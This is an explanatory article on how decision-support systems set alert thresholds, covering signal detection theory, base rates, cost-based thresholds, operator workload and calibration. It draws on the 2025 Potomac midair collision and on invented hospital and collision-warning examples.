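# Alerting rules for decision-support systems: thresholds, highlighting of changes, and when to interrupt a human operator

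## What an alerting rule does and how it can be wrong

A decision-support system collects data, such as a patient's vital signs, the traffic around an airport or the logins on a computer network, and helps a person decide how to respond. Many of these systems also watch the data while the person is busy with something else, and issue an alert when the data show signs of a problem. An alert can be a tone, a light, a line of text or a vibration. The operator is the person who receives the alert, such as a nurse, a pilot, an air traffic controller or a security analyst. The alerting rule determines when the system issues an alert. No such rule is right every time, partly because measurements are noisy and partly because many alerts are forecasts. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, gives the example of predicting conflicts between aircraft,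 where a shift in the wind or a pilot's decision to turn can make a sound prediction wrong.

On the evening of January 29, 2025, one controller in the tower at Reagan National Airport in Washington was handling both airplanes and helicopters. A passenger jet was circling to land on runway 33 while an Army helicopter flew south along the Potomac River, toward the jet's approach path. The tower's radar display has a conflict alert, which compares the tracks of aircraft and signals when two of them may come dangerously close. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the alert activated about 26 seconds before the jet and the helicopter collided, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

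### The parts of an alerting rule

*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on alerts in airliner cockpits, divides an alert function into the sensor, the condition it senses, the processing of that information (including how urgent it is) and the presentation to the crew. If we split the processing more finely and add the person at the end, we get seven parts: measurement, score, threshold, comparison with expectation, timing, message and human response. The tower's conflict alert illustrates each part.

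The measurements came from radar, which got the helicopter's position and speed from its transponder, a radio that replies to radar signals. A rule uses such measurements to compute a score for how dangerous the situation looks. The conflict alert has three independent algorithms, one each for linear, maneuver and proximity conflicts. Some project the flight paths forward, and others use only the aircraft's current positions. The threshold is the score at which the system issues an alert. A bedside monitor works the same way with a simpler score, often just the measured value. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms With Actionability Data* (2025) points out that a value can cross its limit and still lie within the physiological range.

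The next step is to compare the situation with what the operator expects, which many systems don't do. Before the collision, the controller had approved the helicopter crew's request for visual separation, which makes the pilots responsible for seeing the other aircraft and staying clear of it. Homendy (2026), the board's chairwoman, concludes in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that he therefore expected the helicopter to keep out of the way. An alert that contradicts such a belief is more useful to a controller than one about a conflict he is already resolving. The tower's software could not distinguish these cases because air traffic systems on the ground give controllers no way to register that they have seen a hazard and acted on it, as Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) explain in *Signal Design Handbook*.

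How much an alert can achieve depends on its lead time, the time between the alert and the last moment at which action still helps. Here the lead time was shorter than 26 seconds, because the controller had to speak and a pilot had to hear him and turn. The alert also came on during his exchange with a medical helicopter. An earlier alert would have left more time, but the further ahead a rule predicts, the more often it will be wrong. Colcombe notes that a system with almost no look-ahead could be perfectly accurate and still leave the pilot no time to escape.

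The message consisted of a tone, a flashing "CA" beside each aircraft and an entry in a list on the screen. It was the same whichever of the three algorithms triggered it, so the controller had to work out how serious the conflict was.

According to the NTSB, the controller reacted about 6 seconds after the alert began. He asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it, but a 0.8-second press of a microphone key in the helicopter blocked the words "pass behind that". Homendy says the controller should have issued a safety alert to both crews, giving the position of the traffic and an instruction such as a turn or a climb. He had 12 aircraft on his frequency, and the short question took less thought than the full warning would have. He also recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so it is uncertain how much the alert contributed to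 his response.

### Four possible outcomes

That alert was a success if we judge it only by whether it detected a real conflict. A system can alert or not, and the case it checks can be a real event or a harmless one, so there are four possible outcomes. The rest of the argument uses an invented example in which a hospital system scores 1,000 patients once each, and 100 of them later deteriorate.

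| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alerts | 84 hits | 143 false alarms | 227 |
| System is silent | 16 misses | 757 correct silences | 773 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four quantities follow from the counts:

- The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real events for which the system alerts: 84/100, or 84%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases for which it alerts: 143/900, or about 16%.
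- The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases checked: 100/1,000, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 84/227, or 37%.

People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. In this hospital, 16% of the 900 healthy patients set off an alert, but 63% of the 227 alerts concern healthy patients. Nurses experience the second figure, which rises as the event becomes rarer, even if the detector does not change.

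Cases are harder to count when a system monitors continuously. A case could be an hour, a flight, or a single radar update for one pair of aircraft, and the choice greatly changes the number of correct silences and therefore the false-alarm rate. The positive predictive value avoids this problem because it uses only the alerts.

### False alerts and nuisance alerts

The table also does not separate false alerts from nuisance alerts, a difference that matters a great deal when repairing a rule. A false alert reports a condition that does not exist, as when a patient's movement disturbs the signal and the monitor registers an abnormal heart rhythm. A nuisance alert is technically correct but calls for no action by the operator. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe an aircraft that descends steeply and sets off a minimum-altitude warning, although its pilot plans to level off at a safe height.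 They also describe two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways that briefly point toward each other. The system correctly predicts that they could collide if they hold their present courses, but they are about to turn.

The second example is a borderline case. The alert is correct but useless if it means "these aircraft will collide unless one of them turns", and false if it means "these aircraft are going to collide". The two-by-two table has the same ambiguity, because its cells depend on how the event is defined. Suppose a patient's reading dips to 89% for two seconds on a monitor with an oxygen limit of 90%, then recovers. The alert is a hit if the event is "oxygen below 90%", but a false alarm if the event is "patient needs help". A manufacturer and a ward that define the event differently could therefore report very different positive predictive values for the same machine,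 both calculated correctly.

Published figures for the conflict alert seem to differ for this reason. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite an estimate that 44% of conflict alerts around airports, and 62% of those along the routes between them, required no intervention. The NTSB, drawing on a 2007 analysis of 607 alerts by Allendoerfer and colleagues, puts nuisance alerts at 81–87%. That analysis also found that when controllers acted, they had done so before the alert in 67% of cases. Adding 67% of the remaining 56% to the 44% gives just over 81%, and the same calculation starting from 62% gives just over 87%. So the higher figures apparently include alerts about real conflicts that the controller was already dealing with. Those are also nuisance alerts by the definition used here, because they require no further action.

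Hospitals make a similar distinction. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review, sorts alerts into technically false ones, technically correct ones without clinical relevance, and "actionable" ones, which are both correct and relevant. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method* counts an alert as actionable only if staff must intervene against a physiological deterioration within a certain time. Merely assessing the patient does not count. This is probably too strict for some purposes, since an alert can be useful because it makes a nurse check the patient, and the FAA guidance accepts awareness as a legitimate purpose of an alert. A designer has to decide whether such alerts count as actionable before measuring anything.

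False and nuisance alerts also need different remedies. A cleaner sensor or a better signal filter removes false alerts but may leave every nuisance alert in place. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) traces nuisance alerts to tightly coupled equipment (where one disturbance can set off alerts on several connected machines), small fluctuations and information irrelevant to safety. To suppress these alerts, a rule needs information about the context, and often about what the operator already knows. Most of the publications in the intensive-care review that try to reduce the number of alerts address only technical correctness. But US rules for airliners, as given in FAA (2022), require designers to "minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts", and in particular to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts.

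### Signal detection theory

How many misses and false alarms a system produces depends on how well it separates events from harmless cases and on where the designer sets the threshold. Signal detection theory treats these as two separate quantities. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of patients who stay well and the scores of those who deteriorate form two bell curves of equal width. The curve for deteriorating patients lies further to the right, but the two overlap, so a patient who will deteriorate can have the same score as one who will stay well.

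The distance between the two peaks, in units of the standard deviation (the usual measure of a bell curve's width), is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = (average score of events − average score of harmless cases) / standard deviation

A d′ of zero means that the curves coincide and the score is worthless. The criterion is the position of the threshold on the axis. Everything to the right of it produces an alert. If t is the threshold, counted in standard deviations above the average harmless score, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, then

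false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

The hospital system above has a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, halfway between the peaks. The table below shows how the results for the same 1,000 patients change when the hospital moves the threshold, and then when it buys a better detector.

| Detector | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 278 | 622 |
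| d′ = 2 | 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 |
| d′ = 2 | 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 60 | 840 |
| d′ = 3 | 1.5 | 93 | 7 | 60 | 840 |

With the original detector, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 prevents nine misses but adds 135 false alarms. Raising it to 1.5 removes 83 false alarms but adds 15 misses. No change in threshold reduces both, because the two curves are fixed and moving the threshold raises or lowers the share of both that lies above it. The detector with a d′ of 3 has as few misses as the original at its lowest setting and as few false alarms as the original at its highest.

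The calculation also works in reverse, giving the detector's quality from the observed rates. If z is the inverse of Φ, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations, then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). For the hospital, the 84% hit rate converts to about +1 and the 16% false-alarm rate to about −1, so d′ is about 2. This is useful because a system that annoys everybody may have a good detector and a badly placed threshold, which is much easier to fix than a bad detector.

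Designers tend to prefer false alarms to misses. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, describe the usual practice as fail-safe, meaning that designers minimize misses and accept the extra alerts. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on the airliner in the Potomac collision, is an exception at low altitude. It issues a traffic advisory (a voice saying "Traffic, traffic") when another aircraft may be a threat, and a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, if the threat grows. During a descent, it issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, calls this cut-off a trade-off to minimize nuisance alerts. In terms of the theory, it amounts to an infinitely high threshold for resolution advisories during the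 last part of every flight, which rules out both false alarms and hits. The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but pilots learn not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone.

The other option is to raise d′, with better measurements or a better score. Wagner describes ACAS X, the next generation of the cockpit system, which uses both the transponder replies that TCAS II already uses and the satellite-based positions that aircraft broadcast, and processes them with improved algorithms.

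A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate on the vertical axis against its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. The three settings of the hospital's first detector give points at (7%, 69%), (16%, 84%) and (31%, 93%). A threshold so high that the system never alerts is at the bottom left corner, and one so low that it always alerts is at the top right. A score that does no better than chance produces the diagonal between those corners. A better detector's curve bows further toward the top left, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

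The area under the ROC curve summarizes the detector's performance as the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is 0.5 for the diagonal, about 0.92 for a d′ of 2 and about 0.98 for a d′ of 3. Unlike d′, the ROC curve does not require bell-shaped scores, and an engineer can draw it from any set of cases with known outcomes. The area can mislead when two curves cross, because the detector with the larger area may be worse at the false-alarm rates a ward could tolerate. The curve also leaves out the base rate, so a nurse cannot use it alone to work out how many of tonight's alerts will be correct.

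### The operator's side

The curve also does not cover what the operator does with the alerts, which the field describes with three more terms. Alarm fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many or irrelevant ones. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes it in intensive care as a lack of response due to sensory overload and desensitization. Compliance means acting on an alert as if the problem were real. Reliance means leaving the task unchecked when the system gives no alert. The system is installed to allow some reliance, which frees the operator for other work, but Colcombe warns that an operator who stops looking at the underlying data altogether will miss whatever the system misses.

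## Setting a threshold from costs and base rates

To choose a threshold, a designer needs to know how bad each kind of error is and how common the event is, because a ROC curve alone gives no reason to prefer one threshold to another. Decision theory combines these two factors in a short formula. For rare events, the formula often gives thresholds at which nearly all alerts are false.

### From costs to a threshold

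Suppose a system estimates that a patient will deteriorate with probability p. An alert will be false with probability 1 − p, and silence will be a miss with probability p. If a false alarm costs C_false and a miss costs C_miss, the expected losses are

loss from alerting = (1 − p) × C_false

loss from silence = p × C_miss

The system should alert when silence would cost more, that is, when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Solving for p gives the threshold:

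alert when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The cost of an error is the harm from the wrong response minus the harm from the right response to the same case. Suppose a deterioration does 1,000 arbitrary units of harm if nobody notices it and 800 if a nurse arrives early, counting her time. A visit to a patient who is well costs 1 unit. A miss then costs 200 units, because the other 800 would occur even with an early visit. The threshold is 1/(1 + 200), or about 0.5%. Using the full 1,000 as the cost of a miss would lower the threshold to about 0.1% and send nurses to many patients whose risk does not justify the visit.

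Out of 201 patients exactly at the 0.5% threshold, 200 will stay well and one will deteriorate. Alerting on them breaks even, because 200 wasted visits cost as much as one missed deterioration. Patients further above the threshold deteriorate more often, so the positive predictive value over all alerts is higher than 0.5%, though it can still be very low.

Many detectors produce a score that is not a probability. For these the rule has an equivalent form based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among real events than among harmless cases. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event after seeing the score equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. (Odds are p/(1 − p), so a base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.) The system should alert when the resulting odds exceed C_false/C_miss, which gives

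alert when likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate)/base rate × C_false/C_miss

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, use this version as the yardstick for their experiments on how people set thresholds. It keeps the base rate and the costs apart, so a designer can see what happens when only one of them changes. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, the best position for the threshold is

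t = d′/2 + ln(required likelihood ratio)/d′

In the earlier hospital example, d′ is 2, the base rate is 10% and the threshold is 1.0. That threshold is halfway between the peaks, where the likelihood ratio is 1, so it is best if a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 would be best if a miss cost about 24 times as much, and a threshold of 1.5 if it cost about 3 times as much. Choosing any of these thresholds implies a ratio between the two costs, even if nobody at the hospital has worked it out.

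If a miss costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold falls to −0.55, which is below the average score of the patients who stay well. The system would then alert for 737 of the 1,000 patients, 638 of whom would stay well, and would miss about one deterioration. This threshold minimizes the expected cost, but no ward could work with that many alerts. A better detector would help more than any other threshold.

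### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The hospital's event is fairly common. Many alerting systems watch for something much rarer, and then even a detector with impressive error rates produces mostly false alerts. The positive predictive value follows from Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% will produce mostly false alarms if the event occurs once in 1,000 cases. A million cases contain 1,000 events, and the detector alerts for 950 of them. It also alerts for 5% of the 999,000 harmless cases, which is 49,950. Only 950 of its 50,900 alerts are correct, or about 1 in 54.

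For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarms would have to fall to 950, the same as the number of correct alerts. The false-alarm rate would then be 950/999,000, or about 0.095%, which is 53 times lower than before. With bell-shaped scores, keeping the hit rate at 95% would require a d′ of about 4.75 instead of 3.3. The designer could instead raise the threshold on the existing detector until half its alerts are correct, but the detector would then miss half of all events.

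In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued that only a small proportion of collision warnings would precede a real collision, because drivers are so rarely about to crash. They accepted that a warning system could combine a high hit rate with a low false-alarm rate, since engineers already had cheap and reliable radars, low-noise sensors and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions. But false warnings would still be a problem, because experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike them. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had noted the same problem for automated detectors in general, even very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds.

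Improving the sensor therefore addresses only part of the problem. Engineers can also raise the base rate by checking only cases in which an event is more likely. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example in which a positive result is more likely to be correct for a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever than for someone picked at random, because the disease is far more common among people with those symptoms. If the detector above checked only a group in which 1 case in 50 was an event, 28% of its alerts would be correct instead of 2%. However, it would miss any event outside the group, and the gain would be smaller if its score already accounted for the signs that define the group.

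### Setting the threshold for the detector and operator together

The table below applies four thresholds to the same detector and the same million cases. The cost column adds up the misses and false alarms, counting each miss as 200 false alarms, as in the first example. It assumes that somebody responds properly to every alert. The last column instead gives the number of events found by an operator who has time to check only 10,000 alerts and picks them at random.

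| False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Alerts that are correct | Total cost | Events found with 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 59,950 | 187 |
| 1.6% | 876 | 16,414 | 5.1% | 41,214 | 507 |
| 0.92% | 824 | 9,176 | 8.2% | 44,376 | 824 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 500 | 50% | 100,500 | 500 |

For an operator who never tires, the best setting has a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, although about 95% of its alerts are false. The setting at which half the alerts are correct misses so many events that it costs more than twice as much, so positive predictive value alone is a poor basis for choosing a setting here.

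But the operator with 10,000 checks finds only 507 events at the supposedly optimal setting. At the next stricter one the operator finds 824, although the detector itself misses more. (If the system displayed its scores, the operator could check the highest first and would find the same 824 at either of the looser settings. This amounts to raising the threshold by hand.)

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, developed this argument much more fully. They treated the automated detector and the operator as two monitors of the same process, receiving noisy, partly correlated signals. When the detector alerts, the operator may look at the data, confirm or reject the alert, and act. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best hit and false-alarm rates for the detector alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best for the detector and operator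 together, and that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the operator's workload when setting it.

Their threshold differs because the operator, not the detector, makes the final decision, combining the alert with other evidence. In the table's first row an alert multiplies the odds of an event by 19 (95% divided by 5%), and in the last row by about 1,000. An operator who then examines the case should require less evidence of danger after an alert than after silence, and the difference should be larger when the alert is more informative. The examination adds less when the operator's errors are correlated with the detector's, as they tend to be when both use the same noisy signal.

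The joint optimum is not always a stricter threshold. An operator with plenty of time can dismiss false alerts with little effort, which is a reason to set the threshold low. A busy operator will check fewer alerts, or check them less carefully. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm that responds to the faintest trace of smoke. If people learn to ignore it, more fires may go unnoticed than with a less sensitive alarm.

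The operator's behavior can also change the costs in the formula. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, give an illustrative example for a system that warns bus drivers about pedestrians. The bus meets 10 real threats every 100 miles. The probability that it hits the pedestrian is 0.1% after a correct warning and 10% after a miss. Each false alarm also carries a 1% risk of a collision. A collision costs $2 million.

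| Setting | Correct warnings | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Loose | 9.9 | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

A miss costs $198,000 more than a correct warning, and a false alarm costs $20,000, so preventing one miss justifies about 10 false alarms. Moving from the strict to the middle setting is worthwhile because it prevents one miss and adds only one false alarm. Moving from the middle to the loose setting is not, because it prevents only 0.9 misses and adds 17 false alarms, or about 19 per miss prevented.

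Nadler and his coauthors point out that the optimum is easy to find only if the collision probabilities stay the same at every threshold, and they expect those probabilities to change. A driver who almost never gets a false warning may come to trust the system and watch the road less closely, so each miss becomes more dangerous. C_miss and C_false then depend on the threshold they are used to calculate. The formula still gives a sensible starting point, but the designer has to measure what operators do at that threshold and calculate again.

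In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000) compared a joint threshold, calculated for driver and system as a team, with the threshold that would be best for a single decision-maker. Drivers in a simulator earned money for safe decisions about overtaking, and a system warned them when the gap was probably too small. With the single-decision-maker threshold, the system missed no dangerous gaps but gave frequent false alarms. With the joint threshold, it missed some dangerous gaps and gave no false alarms. A third threshold was so high that the system never gave a warning.

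Drivers did best with the team threshold, as the theory had predicted, even though it produced more misses than the single-decider threshold. The single-decider threshold was better than no warnings, but four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored its warnings and made risky attempts to pass, possibly because of earlier false alarms. Because the study had only ten drivers, who were playing for money, it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be on a real road.

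### Who should set the threshold

If the best threshold depends on the operator, it seems natural to let the operator choose it, and many products do. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton mention patient monitors and a breast cancer detection tool that offers nine combinations of sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Some manufacturers sell adjustable systems without guidance on how to adjust them.

Botzer and colleagues report that in a 1998 study by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, people who set the threshold themselves performed nearly as well as people whose system set it optimally, but moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. These findings are compatible if most of the errors were small, because the total cost changes slowly near the optimum. In the hospital example, where a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, moving the threshold from 1.0 to 1.2 raises the total cost by only about 3%.

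Botzer and colleagues then asked what information would help people choose a threshold. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students inspected simulated products using a cue that turned red for a suspected fault and green otherwise. The cue was their only evidence about each product. They knew what percentage of products were faulty (15% or 85%) and how many points they would lose for each error (120 for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the reverse). After every 10 products they could move the cue's threshold.

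One group received no extra information. A second saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each threshold they considered, and a third saw the predictive values, meaning how often a red or green cue would be correct. The predictive-value group lost the fewest points, an average of 8.7 per product, compared with 9.9 for the group that saw hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for the group without extra information. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant. A second experiment with 57 students produced the same ranking.

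Participants who saw predictive values adjusted their thresholds almost correctly when the share of faulty products changed, but no group adjusted enough when the costs changed. On the logarithmic scale of likelihood ratios, the thresholds should have moved by about 1.7 between the two sets of costs but moved by less than 0.5. Many participants said they aimed for about 95% confidence in one kind of event and about 85% in the other. Botzer and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to accept that a good threshold can have a moderate predictive value. Someone who aims for such high confidence would not choose the 1.6% setting in the table above, where only 1 alert in 20 is correct.

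Operators outside the laboratory also have much less information than these students, who saw the cost of every error within seconds. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, identify two obstacles to setting a threshold well: people react strongly to false alerts, and the information they need is difficult to collect. With the 95% detector described above, an operator would receive 999 false alerts for every miss and might never learn about the miss. Most operators in that position would probably raise the threshold.

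Raising the threshold sometimes helps. Wiczorek and Zirk (2019), in *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, simulated a computer security task and compared a fixed low threshold with one that participants could choose. Participants generally preferred high thresholds, especially if they were more inclined to take financial risks. Those with the adjustable system trusted it more, complied with its alerts more often and performed better. But because the fixed threshold was low, the experiment does not show whether the benefit came from having a choice or from a higher threshold, and a fixed high threshold might have done as well. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend adjustable thresholds for less safety-critical uses such as computer security.

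Gadala and her coauthors argue that the threshold should fit both the user and the task, whoever sets it. In their example of a collision alert for drivers, novices may need a more sensitive setting because they often overlook danger. But they may also need a less sensitive one, because they might brake suddenly at a false alert that an expert would ignore. Wet weather could reverse which group needs the more sensitive setting, since it can make hazards harder for experts to see and sudden braking more dangerous for novices. Only a test with the actual system and representative drivers can determine which effect is larger.

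In a test of the general idea, 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell checker that highlighted suspicious words without suggesting corrections. On the easier texts, the sensitive setting highlighted all 13 misspellings and 9 correct words, while the less sensitive setting missed 6 misspellings and highlighted 3 correct words. Both settings made 9 errors, so any difference in the final texts came from how people worked with each mix of misses and false alarms.

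The best threshold depended on both the editor's skill and the difficulty of the text. On the easier texts, stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while weaker editors did better with the stricter one. On the harder texts, weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and stronger editors did about equally well with both.

The statistical evidence is weaker for ability alone than for ability and difficulty together. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the better threshold depended on ability, and only one was significant (p = 0.04). Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time. When they also included the difficulty of the text, three of four tests were significant. The size of the benefit in a hospital or a car is unknown.

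The participants could not identify their own best setting. Of the 35 who preferred one of the two settings, the number who chose the one that suited them was not significantly different from chance. Better spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people for whom the choice made a big difference. Gadala and colleagues therefore recommend that suppliers and organizations measure performance with each tool and base guidelines on the results, such as rules for how a trucking company sets its drivers' thresholds. This seems right to me as a default for rare and dangerous events, where operators learn little about misses from their own experience. If operators adjust the threshold themselves, the display should include the predictive values.

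### Calibration and changing base rates

The formula compares a probability with a threshold, so it works only if the probability is accurate. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, about 5% of the patients to whom it assigns a 5% risk deteriorate. Suppose a model overstates small risks tenfold, so that patients with a stated risk of 0.5% really have a risk of 0.05%. A hospital that alerts at a stated risk of 0.5% then acts as if a miss were as bad as about 2,000 false alarms instead of 200.

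A model can have a good ROC curve and still be poorly calibrated. If an engineer halved every predicted probability, the patients would stay in the same order and the curve would not change, but a fixed threshold of 0.5% would select fewer of them. To check calibration, the engineer has to group past cases by predicted risk and compare the prediction in each group with the observed event rate. This takes a lot of data for low thresholds. If a model is calibrated, 2,000 patients with a predicted risk of 0.5% should have 10 events on average, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual.

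If the predicted probabilities don't match the observed frequencies, the engineer can fit a correction that converts one into the other. As long as the correction keeps the cases in the same order, it changes the value of each cut-off but not the hits and false alarms that result. Alternatively, the engineer can add up the cost of misses and false alarms in past cases with the cut-off at each possible score, and choose the score with the lowest total. This method doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but events must be as common in the past cases as in the cases the system will check.

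They often don't. Engineers who train a detector for rare events may assemble a data set in which half the cases are events, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. If the true base rate is 1 in 1,000, the model's probabilities will be far too high. The correction, in terms of odds, is

corrected odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The old odds are 1 to 1 and the new odds are 1 to 999, so a stated probability of 50% really means 0.1%.

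The same thing can happen after deployment. Suppose the hospital, where 10% of patients deteriorate, installs its system on a ward where only 1% do. If the scores of deteriorating patients and of healthy patients are distributed as before, the hit rate stays at 84% and the false-alarm rate at 16%, but the positive predictive value falls from 37% to 5%. If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, the total cost for 1,000 patients on the new ward is about 171, of which 157 comes from false alarms. A system that never alerted would miss all 10 deteriorations, for a cost of 90. With its threshold unchanged, the system is therefore worse than no alerts on this ward, even though its hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same as before.

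Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.2 lowers the cost to about 66. The hit rate is then only 42%, which would probably alarm anyone who did not know the reason. The hospital can calculate the new threshold from the base rate alone, without retraining the model. But if the patients differ in a way that changes what a score means, for example because they are much younger, the hospital has to measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate again on the new ward.

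The hospital also has to be careful about which outcomes it uses for these updates. When a nurse responds to an alert and prevents a deterioration, the records show a patient who triggered an alert and stayed well, which looks like a false alarm. A model recalibrated on those records will underestimate the risk of similar patients, and the system may stop alerting for the people it was helping. To prevent this, the hospital needs to record what the nurses did after each alert, and not count a treated patient as a false alarm just because the patient stayed well.

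## Thresholds on signals that change over time

The hospital in the earlier examples scored each patient once. Most alerting systems compute a new score every minute or every second, so their designers also have to decide how far ahead of an event to alert and what to do when the score hovers near the threshold and keeps crossing it.

### Why early alerts are less certain

A driver approaching a stopped car on a highway needs enough lead time to brake. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, assumes a speed of 60 mph (88 feet per second) and hard braking at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. The approaching car then needs about 150 feet to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds at its original speed.

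Warning systems often use the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. In this example, braking helps only if it starts at a time to collision of 1.7 seconds or more. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond therefore needs an alert at 3.2 seconds, and a distracted driver who takes 3 seconds needs it at 4.7 seconds. Swerving takes less time than braking, but it helps only if there is free space beside the obstacle.

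Alerting drivers when they are 10 seconds away from a stopped car would give almost all of them enough time, but most would brake without help, and the other car may move off. Sensors are also less accurate at long range and can place a roadside object in the driver's lane. As Jones points out, a car on a bend can briefly point at an object beside the road, just as aircraft on curved approaches briefly point toward each other.

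### The system operating characteristic curve

A ROC curve does not show this conflict because it describes only the detector. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, uses a system operating characteristic (SOC) curve, which also covers the movement of the vehicles and the human response. To draw one, an engineer picks a possible threshold and simulates what happens from that moment on, many times with an alert and many times without. This gives two probabilities:

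P(successful alert) = probability of no collision if the system alerts

P(unnecessary alert) = probability of no collision if it stays silent

Each threshold becomes one point on the curve, with the probability of an unnecessary alert on the horizontal axis and the probability of a successful alert on the vertical axis. Unnecessary alerts include both false alerts and nuisance alerts. An alert counts as both successful and unnecessary if the driver avoids a collision after it but would have braked in time anyway. The height of a point above the diagonal is P(successful alert) − P(unnecessary alert), the amount by which the alert reduces the probability of a collision. On the diagonal, alerts don't change that probability. Below it, they cause more collisions than they prevent, for example by distracting drivers during a critical maneuver.

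An invented example applies the curve to forward-collision warnings. Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a stopped car at 60 mph, and none has begun to brake at a time to collision of 5.2 seconds. Each second after that, half of the drivers who have not yet braked start braking on their own. Response times to an alert are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and do not depend on when the driver would have noticed the car without one.

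| Time to collision at alert | Lead time | P(unnecessary alert) | P(successful alert) | Alerts | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | 3.5 s | 91% | nearly 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4.2 s | 2.5 s | 82% | 99.6% | 500 | 2 |
| 3.2 s | 1.5 s | 65% | 82% | 250 | 44 |
| 2.2 s | 0.5 s | 29% | 31% | 125 | 86 |

Without any alerts, 88 of the drivers would crash. Drivers who receive the latest alert are the most likely to need it, but it prevents only two collisions because almost nobody can respond in half a second. The alert at 4.2 seconds prevents 86 collisions, although 82% of the drivers who receive it would have avoided a crash without it. Alerting a second earlier prevents the last two collisions but doubles the number of alerts.

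How well an alert prevents collisions depends heavily on how much response times vary. With a standard deviation of 1 second instead of 0.5, the alert at 4.2 seconds would leave 14 collisions instead of 2. In Kuchar's analysis of rear-end collisions, too, uncertainty about the driver's response time was the main influence on performance, while the expected sensor errors had little effect.

As with a ROC curve, the best point on the SOC curve depends on how serious each of the two errors is. But the SOC curve can move once people start using the system. Jones expects drivers who have had many unnecessary alerts to check whether each new one is real before acting, which slows their response and moves the curve toward the diagonal.

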